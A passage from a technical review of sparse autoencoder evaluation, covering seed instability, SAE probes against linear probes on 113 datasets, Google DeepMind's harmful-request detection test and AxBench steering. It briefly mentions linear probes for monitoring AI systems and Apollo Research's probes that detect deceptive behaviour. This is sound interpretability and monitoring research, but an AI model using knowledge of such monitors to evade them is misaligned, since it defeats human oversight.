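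A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the dominant part of an activation is (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and value 10 reconstructs it perfectly. So do two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 8.33, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK does not favor either solution as long as both fit within its limit on active latents, so different seeds lead to different combinations. Setting one of the two latents to zero leaves (5, 6.67) or (5, −6.67), which has a large sideways error. The latent seems important because removing it upsets this cancellation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of the top latents in four models, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

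An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its value of 10 is penalised less than two values that add up to 16.7. Adding the penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred between seeds from 6% to 95%, and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. A more direct remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

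The dominant direction holds 93% to 96% of the variance in three of the Pythia models Delisle and Tan tested, so explained variance on a trained Pythia model mostly measures how well that one direction is reconstructed. Comparing this score with the score on a randomised version of the model is informative only if the randomised version has a similarly dominant direction. The interpretability comparison is less affected by this direction, because Heap and colleagues sampled latents at random and the latents that together reconstruct the direction are only about 1% of those in use.

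Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the frozen-baseline tests, is much less affected, and its most important latents usually recur between seeds. But one direction still held 78% of the variance at a nearby layer, so an SAE that reproduced only that direction would explain 78% of the total, close to the soft-frozen decoder's 79%. The two studies used different text, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Measuring the variance explained outside that direction would show how much more the baseline captures.

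Researchers can correct for the effect in existing SAEs by excluding from importance rankings any latents that point partly along the dominant direction. The SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues released need little correction, since their unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically only 2% to 5% higher, in relative terms, than the reported share. But removing the direction does not make SAEs reproducible as a whole. Delisle and Tan still found matches in other training runs for only 44% to 68% of latents in the full dictionary.

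## Linear probes and SAE probes on 113 datasets

Random baselines test whether a score is meaningful, but deciding whether an SAE is worth using also requires comparing it with simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks. They tested several conditions in which they expected SAEs to help, and found no consistent advantage in any of them. Their datasets are the basis of sae-probes, the score with the best support in Chanin's audit.

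### Why SAE probes might do better with poor data

An SAE discards some of the information in an activation, while a linear probe can use all of it. Kantamneni and colleagues were therefore not surprised that SAE probes do worse than linear probes when there is plenty of clean, balanced training data. They hoped SAE probes would do better when such data is hard to get.

A linear probe on raw activations can easily learn patterns that fit the training labels only by chance. An activation in Gemma 2 9B, the study's main language model, has about 3,500 entries, and the training sets contained at most 1,024 texts. With more entries than texts, the probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Penalising large weights reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A probe that uses only 16 SAE latents has far fewer ways to fit the data by chance, and if one of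 those latents represents the concept, training only has to identify that latent.

This could help in four situations:

- When data is scarce, a few examples may be enough to identify the right latent but not to set 3,500 weights.
- When classes are unbalanced, the rarer class has the same shortage of examples.
- When some labels are wrong, a probe with a few meaningful inputs can't easily adapt to the errors.
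- When the test texts differ from the training texts (covariate shift), a latent for the concept should still work, while an ordinary probe may have learned some incidental property of the training texts.

### Datasets, classifiers and latents

The easiest tasks include spotting the phrase "living room" in a text. Harder ones include judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the average test set has 1,945 examples. Kantamneni and colleagues used the activation from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text.

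They trained five kinds of baseline on these activations, with ten settings for each:

- logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights;
- logistic regression on at most 100 principal components of the activation;
- k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training activations;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

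Plain logistic regression was the best of the five most often.

For the SAE probes, Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs released by Lieberum and colleagues, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. As in SAEBench, they chose the k latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative texts, but they used only the values at the last token. A latent that averages 4 on positive texts and 0.5 on negative ones therefore ranks above one that averages 20 and 18. They then fitted a logistic regression to the chosen latents, with an L1 penalty on its weights. They used k = 16 for probes that a person can easily inspect and k = 128 for better performance. The two values of k and three SAE sizes gave six SAE probes per dataset.

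In trial runs, SAE probes improved on almost every dataset as k increased. This is some evidence against the original hope, because if one or two latents captured a concept well, adding a hundred more should help little. SAEs with a higher L0 also did better, while width (the number of latents in the SAE) hardly mattered, so the main tests used the SAE with the highest L0 at each width.

Some of these early choices relied on test scores, which Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge as a slight leak of test data. If the leak has any effect, it should help the SAE probes. The choice of layer 20 probably helped the baselines, since they did best there.

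### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues call their main comparison the "quiver of arrows". They imagine a practitioner who has a set of methods (the quiver) and must choose one for each dataset. They then ask whether adding SAE probes to the set improves the practitioner's results. The procedure for each dataset is:

1. Train the five baselines and measure each one's AUROC on validation data, meaning labelled examples held back from training.
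2. Choose the baseline with the highest validation AUROC and measure its AUROC on separate test data.
3. Add the six SAE probes, choose the best of all eleven methods by validation AUROC, and measure that method on the same test data.
4. Subtract the test AUROC in step 2 from the one in step 3.

The difference is the gain from having SAE probes available, which is zero if a baseline has the best validation score both times. The invented scores below show how this procedure can give a different result from a direct comparison.

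| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SAE probe, 16 latents | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| SAE probe, 128 latents | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The practitioner chooses logistic regression when SAE probes aren't available and gets a test score of 0.90. Adding SAE probes changes the choice to the 128-latent probe, which gets 0.89, so the gain is −0.01. The 16-latent probe has the best test score, 0.91, but the practitioner would not choose it because it had the lowest validation score. A researcher who compared only the best test scores would report that SAE probes do better, 0.91 to 0.90.

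Trying many SAE probes makes such false wins more likely. If six SAE probes were as good as the baseline, and each test score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest of the six scores would exceed the baseline's true score by about 0.013 on average. Probes tested on the same texts have correlated errors, so the real effect would be smaller.

The quiver is also fairer to SAEs than a comparison of averages, because a method that is worse on most datasets can still be useful if it is much better on a few and validation data can identify which ones. However, adding six probes at once raises the chance of selecting a probe that scored well on validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this may disadvantage SAEs, but they report that SAE probes also lose to the baselines in direct comparisons.

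### Results in each condition

The quiver needs validation data that resembles the test data. Wrong labels or covariate shift make the two differ, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those conditions.

| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | up to 1,024 balanced training examples | quiver | chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; slight average loss |
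| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | quiver | no meaningful average gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | quiver | no meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | direct | no meaningful average gain at any level |
| Covariate shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts | direct | often worse than logistic regression |

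SAE probes usually lose by a small margin. Kantamneni and colleagues list individual scores for 46 datasets in standard conditions, with an average AUROC of 0.934 for logistic regression and 0.919 for an SAE probe with 128 latents. The SAE probe scored higher on only one of them, a set of common-sense questions. Logistic regression reached at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46, so nearly half the datasets left almost no room for improvement.

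The result for very small training sets is harder to interpret. With only a few examples, most methods had a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. At these sizes, the test mostly shows that choosing an SAE probe by default brought no average gain, and it gives little evidence about whether a practitioner with better validation data could have identified the datasets where SAE probes do better.

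Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, except the one for covariate shift. SAE probes again brought no significant improvement, though they did unusually well on a few datasets.

### Why the latents did not transfer

Meaningful latents should have helped most under covariate shift. Three of the eight tests translated the texts into another language. Three others changed how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of existing grammar and logic tasks.

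In the "living room" task, one latent separated the English texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The latent's automatic description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", did not mention this limit.

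They also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the drop. For three tasks, they had one language model describe the top eight latents and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on altered texts by 0.024 in the "living room" task and by 0.052 in a logic task, but did not help in a task about politicians. These gains were much smaller than the drop, so Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the main problem was latents that don't generalise. Translation may exaggerate this problem if the SAEs were trained mostly on English text.

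### Apparent wins and better baselines

SAEs seemed more promising for finding faults in datasets. One latent separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to find that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. The difference is a spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the label in this dataset but has nothing to do with the concept.

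They later found that an ordinary probe could have led them to the same fault. They ran the logistic-regression probe for this task on 2.8 million tokens of general text, and the tokens with the highest probe values were also mostly punctuation.

The second case involved CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of its apparent mistakes turned out to be errors in CoLA's labels, such as "He will can go", which is labelled grammatical. Logistic regression also found wrongly labelled sentences, such as "Rub the cloth on the baby torn".

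In this case the baseline did not fully match the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote as the correct answer. The vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than the 128-latent probe did, and the 128-latent probe agreed with it considerably more often than logistic regression did.

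This advantage is less impressive than it looks, because all three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set. A classifier that does better on the disputed quarter must do worse on the other three quarters. For instance, a gain of 30 percentage points on the disputed sentences means a loss of about 10 points on the rest. The vote is also not fully reliable, since it rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but correct English.

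The third apparent win came from using every token instead of only the last. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a dataset about biological weapons. They used each latent's highest value across the text, and for the baseline they did the same with each entry of the raw activation. This baseline was poor because a single entry usually has no clear meaning, whereas a latent's maximum shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text.

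Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one, called an attention-pooled probe. It learns two directions, q and v. At each token t with activation xₜ, the product xₜ·q determines how much the token counts, and xₜ·v measures the evidence for the concept:

output = sum over tokens of softmax(xₜ·q) × (xₜ·v)

Suppose a text has three tokens, with xₜ·q equal to 0, 2 and 0, and xₜ·v equal to −1, 3 and −1. The softmax gives the middle token 79% of the weight and the other two 11% each. The output is about 2.1, while a plain average of the evidence would be 0.33.

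The table shows how the choice of baseline changed the result. The percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets with published scores, although the paper describes a sample of 60.

| SAE probe | Baseline | Share of datasets on which SAEs win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | last token only | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, chosen by validation | last token or attention-pooled, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

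On the 46 datasets, the attention-pooled probe averaged an AUROC of 0.940, and SAE probes that used the highest values averaged 0.924. In the Manhattan task, the SAE probe scored 0.805, above the last-token baseline's 0.780 but below the attention-pooled probe's 0.872. Most of the SAE probe's apparent advantage came from giving it more of the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues were themselves misled by false wins during the project. SAE probes at first seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets, but the researchers were picking the best method by its test score. When they used validation scores instead, they could not reliably tell which method would do better. They conclude that researchers should put as much effort into improving the baseline as into improving the SAE probe. Otherwise, a new method may appear better only because researchers tried more versions of it.

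### What a probe comparison can't settle

Every task in the study had labels for an already named concept, so the results provide little evidence about how useful SAEs are for discovering unexpected concepts.

A probe combines all the useful cues into one direction, while an SAE can list them separately. A spurious cue that is only the second or third strongest might therefore be easier to find with SAE latents, even on a labelled dataset. One latent had an AUROC of about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks, which Kantamneni and colleagues attribute to the length of the texts. However, its description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, so anyone relying on it would have missed the length cue. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that ready-made descriptions and example texts for many latents still make this kind of search quicker with SAEs.

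They also point out that even a list of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest repeating the study on board-game models, where researchers know more about the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar gap with planted features, so the gap does not depend on messy real-world labels.

Another objection is to the use of a single layer. In the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an online post about the study, a reader noted that a concept might correspond to a few latents at some other layer. At the chosen layer, an ordinary probe could still do fairly well by combining many weak cues, but a probe limited to a few latents would suffer more. The reader proposed including several layers in the quiver. The reply was that using one layer somewhat favours ordinary probes but probably didn't make a big difference.

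### Studies in which SAE probes win

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. They pooled latents across all tokens, used all of the SAE's latents instead of a small selection, and converted each latent to 0 or 1. Their baseline used only the last token. Converting latents to 0 or 1 made SAE probes worse in Kantamneni and colleagues' own multi-token tests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, because the two studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

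Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) provides a stronger counterexample. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, built probes to find names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. For privacy reasons, it trained the probes on artificial messages and tested them on real ones. SAE probes found more of the personal information in the real messages than either ordinary or attention probes. They were also more robust when some training labels were wrong.

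Goodfire tried several versions of the attention probe and many settings, so weak baselines are not an obvious explanation here. Goodfire suggests its results may differ because the gap between artificial and real messages was larger than in earlier tests, because its SAE was relatively narrow, or because the task was to classify individual tokens. Much of the text was in Japanese, and SAE probes had no advantage on English alone. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure and beat them on another.

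This is good evidence that SAE probes can be the best probes for a particular job. But it comes from one task, on private data that other researchers can't easily retest, and the 113-dataset study also included a few tasks on which SAE probes performed better.

### Newer SAE designs

To test whether SAE design had improved, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU SAE to Matryoshka SAEs. They used SAEs of the same width on Gemma 2 2B, with 16 latents per probe. Newer designs scored slightly higher on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

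*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) tested a newer SAE design on the same 113 datasets. The SAE first applies a learned linear transformation to the activation, then uses the same set of directions both to detect latents and to reconstruct the transformed activation. It outperformed the earlier SAEs in the comparison on SAEBench's smaller set of probing tasks. On the 113 datasets, the improvement was only marginal, and a Matryoshka SAE from 2024 did better at one of the two layers.

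Noroozi and colleagues nevertheless write that improved SAEs, including their own, have addressed the objections from the 2025 study. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. They tested only standard conditions, without scarce data, wrong labels or covariate shift. Their baseline on raw activations was also weaker than the 2025 study's, because it used only a few selected entries of each activation. In the 2025 study, SAE probes failed to beat logistic regression on the full activation, and beating the weaker baseline doesn't show that newer SAEs can do so.

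## Google DeepMind's test on detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAE probes on the practically important task of recognising when a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, 2025). A linear probe solved the task almost perfectly, and SAE probes did worse, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

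### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Smith and colleagues labelled each prompt by what the user wanted, regardless of how the model replied. A harmful request was therefore still labelled harmful even if the user had disguised it well enough for the model to comply.

The training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. DeepMind tested the probes on a separate out-of-distribution set, made up of kinds of prompt absent from the training data. This set combined a different collection of harmful requests, toxic-sounding prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data.

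Smith and colleagues made both sets harder by disguising some harmful requests as innocent ones. They also put harmful-looking text into prompts whose only task was a harmless operation on the words. The out-of-distribution set used different disguises and harmless operations from the training set. Where disguises varied in strength, they put the weaker ones in the training set. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the out-of-distribution set.

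The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where probes worked most reliably. Taking the highest value over all tokens worked slightly better than using only the value at the marker that ends the user's message. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about harmful content at this marker, which would explain why pooling over tokens helped less here than in Anthropic's study of biological weapons.

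The SAE probes used either one latent or between 2 and 50. Smith and colleagues chose the latents in two ways, by the difference in average value between harmful and harmless prompts and by a regression with an L1 penalty, and got similar results from both. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts but hoped that a few meaningful latents would transfer better to unfamiliar ones.

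### The linear probe left little room to win

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Smith and colleagues were surprised that it did so well on such a complex concept, and they suggest using linear probes to monitor AI systems, because the probes need little compute.

Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set, although the best one came close to the linear probe on out-of-distribution prompts in some cases. Five latents closed most of the gap. With about 20, the SAE probes fitted the training set and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kinds, but they were clearly worse on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

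The linear probe's score of 0.999 also left almost no room for an SAE probe to do better, so the task could reveal a weakness in SAEs but not a real advantage. A harder task, on which the linear probe made more mistakes, would have tested the original prediction better. The result does have some independent support. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

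The SAEs might have done badly because they were trained on the wrong text. The team had trained its original SAEs for the chat model on web text formatted as user messages, with none of the model's replies. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on real chats and trained the old ones further on chats. Both helped about equally, but further training closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Resetting some latents to make room for new concepts made no significant difference, and neither did adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data. Smith and colleagues say their setup may have been too noisy to distinguish these variants.

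### Probing the reconstruction

A probe on 20 latents can fail because the SAE has lost the relevant information or because 20 latents are too few to express it. To separate these possibilities, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. For a probe direction v, the evidence in an activation x splits into two parts:

v·x = v·x̂ + v·(x − x̂)

A probe on the reconstruction x̂ has access only to the first part. Because x̂ is a sum of latent directions, this probe can use every active latent at once, so a poor score can't be due to choosing too few latents. The table shows how much lower the probe scored on the reconstruction than on the original activation.

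| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kinds | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these differences are in AUROC, as the team's other scores are, the original SAE lowers the out-of-distribution score from 0.999 to about 0.95. A probe on the SAE's output would then rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for a probe on the raw activation. The score barely drops on prompts like those in the training data.

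Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. Given the small losses on familiar prompts, the reconstruction may instead keep the information but make some incidental cue more prominent, so that the probe learns a direction that doesn't transfer. Training a probe on reconstructions of the out-of-distribution prompts could distinguish these explanations, because the probe would still do badly if the information were gone.

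Further training on chats closed about half the gap for probes on latents but reduced the out-of-distribution loss by only about a fifth. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the extra training mainly concentrated the concept in fewer latents and recovered little of what the reconstruction had lost.

### Why the few latents did not transfer

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a probe can learn: noise specific to the training examples, spurious correlations that hold only for the kinds of prompt used in training, and the true signal. Both types of probe did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kinds, so noise can't explain the gap. The SAE probes must therefore have relied more on spurious correlations.

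The team had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that each would have its own latent or small group of latents. Smith and colleagues leave open four explanations for the failure:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so that even a perfect SAE would not help. The concept may also be vague and depend on the labellers' values, although it would then be surprising that linear probes transfer so well.
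- The basic concepts may exist in the model, but the SAE may not learn them cleanly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so the probe has to approximate them with others.
- The SAE may represent spurious cues just as well as real ones, which would give a sparse probe no reason to prefer the real ones.

The researchers suspect a mixture of causes. Unclean or missing latents would require better SAEs, while a concept that can't be built from a few latents would be a more basic problem for the method. The reconstruction results are some evidence that directions are missing, but they do not rule out the other explanations.

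### Formatting cues in the data

The SAEs were more useful for finding faults in the datasets. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The datasets also differed in formatting; for example, some prompts ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before running the main comparison.

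The clean-up also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same cues and generalised worse without it. The published comparison may therefore understate how useful the SAE was to the project as a whole. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, but they acknowledge that Kantamneni and colleagues used an ordinary probe to find similar faults.

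Researchers can use SAEs this way without having one for the model they want to monitor. The fault is in the data, so they can inspect a dataset with a smaller model's SAEs before using that dataset to train a probe on a larger model.

### Weighting interpretability by frequency

Smith and colleagues also changed how they averaged automated interpretability scores. The usual average counts every latent equally, however often it fires. If latent i has score sᵢ and fires on a share fᵢ of tokens, the two averages are

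plain average = (s₁ + … + s_M) ÷ M

frequency-weighted average = (f₁s₁ + … + f_M s_M) ÷ (f₁ + … + f_M)

The weighted average is closer to what a researcher sees when looking at the latents active on ordinary text. Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case, an SAE in which most latents each detect one pair of tokens and a few uninterpretable latents do nearly all the reconstruction.

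Suppose 9,900 latents detect token pairs, and each scores 0.9 and fires on one token in 100,000. Another 100 latents each score 0.1 and fire on half of all tokens. The plain average score is 0.89. But about 50 latents are active on a typical token, and almost all of them are uninterpretable, so the average weighted by firing frequency is only 0.10.

Real SAEs also have latents that fire very often and are hard to interpret. An L0 penalty does not discourage them, because L0 is the sum of the firing rates. Ten latents that fire on 50% of tokens add 5 to L0, as do 500 latents that fire on 1%. Smith and colleagues added a term based on the squares of the firing rates, which add up to 2.5 for the ten frequent latents and 0.05 for the 500 rare ones.

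In JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents, the new penalty largely removed the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. Unweighted averages of interpretability showed no clear pattern across SAE designs. Weighted averages usually fell as L0 rose, and they tended to be higher with the new penalty than with the standard JumpReLU design.

Smith and colleagues are not sure it is right to remove frequent latents. Some may represent something real that nobody has yet interpreted, and the penalty may only split one obscure latent into several rarer ones. The weighted average is also affected by any weakness in the scores, including that single-word latents tend to score well even in untrained networks.

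### The team's decision

Smith and colleagues write that the probing results were disheartening but would not have changed the team's plans on their own. They also considered the results on 113 datasets, failed attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from models, SAEs' losses to other methods at steering in AxBench, and known faults such as absorption. To them, the successes that included a clear comparison with baselines seemed mostly niche or contrived. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, finding tasks where they beat simpler methods should not be so hard.

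The team decided to give basic SAE research lower priority "for the moment". Smith and colleagues expect SAEs to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but not to transform interpretability. They speculate that the field has invested too much in SAEs, though they do not claim that everyone should stop working on them. They recommend that further SAE research focus on understanding and fixing known faults instead of improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The team would consider returning to the subject if it found an important and tractable question, or if others made progress on the main problems.

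### Objections to the test

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that probing with a few latents does not test whether an SAE has broken activations down correctly. He argued that even with a perfect list of concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them might generalise no better than an ordinary one. He thought the experiment tested whether such restrictions help, and that the result was more relevant to interpretability in general than to SAEs.

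Neel Nanda, who leads the team, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so failing where linear probes succeed counts against SAEs. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He added that team members disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. He and others had used this method to remove gender cues from a profession classifier without any data labelled by gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

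Another commenter on the team's post noted that the labels express a human concept, while the model may use a slightly different one. The board-game tests have the same problem. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do instead, such as whether it will refuse. This would better test whether latents explain the model's behaviour, but detecting harmful requests still requires the human concept.

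### SAEs in the team's later work

The team continued to train SAEs for other researchers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs and related tools for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They made the chat versions by training existing SAEs further on the model's own replies, as in the harmful-intent experiment. A strong frequency penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and rarer latents again tended to be more interpretable. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about research into new SAE designs, and ask others to look for practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, confirms that basic SAE research was still a low priority.

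That month, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the team's conclusion to the whole field. It calls the team's reliance on reconstruction and sparsity scores in 2024 a significant tactical error, because nobody knew what a given score meant for the usefulness of an SAE. The team says it learned far more from practical tasks, including the harmful-intent experiment. It now regards SAEs as a powerful way to discover unexpected things, but prefers to build a labelled dataset once researchers know what they are looking for. It acknowledges a counterexample in detecting personal information, where Goodfire found that SAE probes had an advantage. The team's posts from mid-2026, listed in Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, cover topics such as models' awareness of being tested and the effects of fine-tuning, and none has SAEs in its title.

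Some critics reject the emphasis on practical tasks. One commenter on the team's new strategy argued that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can predict their uses. A 2026 essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that interpretability methods have to compete with black-box methods that don't carry the same extra burdens. Researchers may then keep the methods that score well, whether or not they produce understanding. This is a reasonable objection to judging SAEs as explanations by how well they detect harmful requests, but it is not a reason to prefer an SAE probe for detecting them.

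## AxBench: concept detection and steering against simple baselines

A direction in activation space can be used to detect a concept, by measuring how far an activation points along it, or to steer the model, by adding more of it while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on the same concepts and compared SAEs with probes, prompting and other simple methods. SAEs did badly at both. Google DeepMind's team cited the steering result when it gave SAE research a lower priority, but later researchers have argued that *AxBench* used the wrong latents.

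### Data for 500 concepts

AxBench takes its concepts from labels that a language model wrote for the latents of SAEs released by Lieberum and colleagues. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. AxBench has four lists of 500 concepts, one for each layer tested (layers 10 and 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B). A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees".

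GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positive examples. It first classified each concept as text, code or mathematics, then answered instructions of that kind in a way that included the concept. The negative examples, which all concepts share, are ordinary answers to other instructions of all three kinds. Each concept has 72 positive and 72 negative examples for training.

Ordinary negatives are easy to reject, so the test data for detection also include hard negatives. GPT-4o mini listed words connected with a concept, kept those with more than one meaning, and wrote passages that use them in a different sense. For the apple-tree concept, a hard negative might be about an Apple laptop. A detector that responds to the word "apple" would wrongly fire on it.

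### The methods

Most of the methods produce a single direction w. To detect a concept, they compute x·w for the activation x at each token and combine the values into one score for the text. To steer, they replace x with x + αw, where α is the strength of the edit.

- Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive texts. If the averages are (1, 1) and (3, 1), the direction is (2, 0).
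- The linear probe uses the weights of a trained classifier as its direction.
- The SAE method uses the latent whose label supplied the concept. It detects with the latent's value and steers with the latent's decoder direction.
- SAE-A ignores the label and chooses a latent with the training examples. It takes each latent's highest value in each text, computes the AUROC, and keeps the latent with the best one.
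- Prompting uses plain language. For detection, a language model judges whether the concept is present. For steering, GPT-4o mini writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes in front of the user's request.
- Word counts, for detection only, are the input to a classifier that never uses the model's activations.
- LoRA and LoReFT, for steering only, are forms of fine-tuning with few trainable numbers. LoRA adds small matrices to the model's weights, and LoReFT learns a transformation of its activations.

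Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), which learns one direction for both purposes. During training, it reads the concept's strength at each token t and uses the highest readings to decide how strongly to steer:

aₜ = ReLU(xₜ·w)

xₜ is replaced by xₜ + (average of the k largest readings) × w

loss = −log(probability of the training response) + λ × (sum of the other readings)

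Suppose a text has four tokens with readings of 0, 1, 6 and 4, and k is 2. The method then adds 5w at every token, and the penalty is λ × 1. The first term of the loss trains the direction to make the model more likely to write about the concept. The second pushes the direction's readings on most other tokens toward zero. After training, the experimenter sets the steering strength by hand.

### Detection

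The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the four layers.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 |
| Prompting | 0.929 |
| SAE-A (latent chosen with labelled data) | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE (latent chosen by its label) | 0.695 |

The SAE should have had an advantage, because every concept came from the label of one of its own latents, yet it scored 0.695. An on-off detector would get the same score if it fired on 40% of the positive texts and 1% of the negative ones. So a latent can be quite precise and still score this badly if it misses most of the texts that its label seems to describe.

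SAE-A uses the same dictionary and closes 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. So for most concepts, the SAE does have a latent that detects the concept fairly well, but its label doesn't lead researchers to it. Needing SAE-A to find the latent weakens one of the main attractions of SAEs, which is that they need no labelled data. Anyone with the labelled examples to run SAE-A could subtract two averages instead and get a slightly better detector.

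A classifier that uses only word counts, not the model's activations, achieves 94% of the best method's lead over guessing, which raises doubts about the data. GPT-4o mini was told to include the concept and probably did so with obvious words. The hard negatives don't stop word counts from working, because the surrounding words reveal which meaning is intended. For example, "orchard" and "blossom" appear with the fruit sense of "apple", while "laptop" and "battery" appear with the company. Positive and negative texts also answer different instructions, so any mathematics in a text is a useful clue when the concept is mathematical.

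The detection test therefore reveals little about whether a method finds concepts that go beyond vocabulary. It is still evidence against the labelled latents, which did much worse than word counts on an easy task. Making positive texts rare did not help the latents either. When Wu and colleagues added negatives until only about 1% of the texts were positive, the methods ranked in much the same order by F1 score.

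### How AxBench scores steering

For steering, each method has to bring a concept into the model's answers to unrelated requests. AxBench uses ten requests per concept, five to choose the strength of the edit and five to score it. GPT-4o mini then acts as a judge and gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions:

- the concept score, for whether the answer clearly includes the concept;
- the instruction score, for whether the answer is related to the request;
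- the fluency score, for whether the answer reads naturally.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

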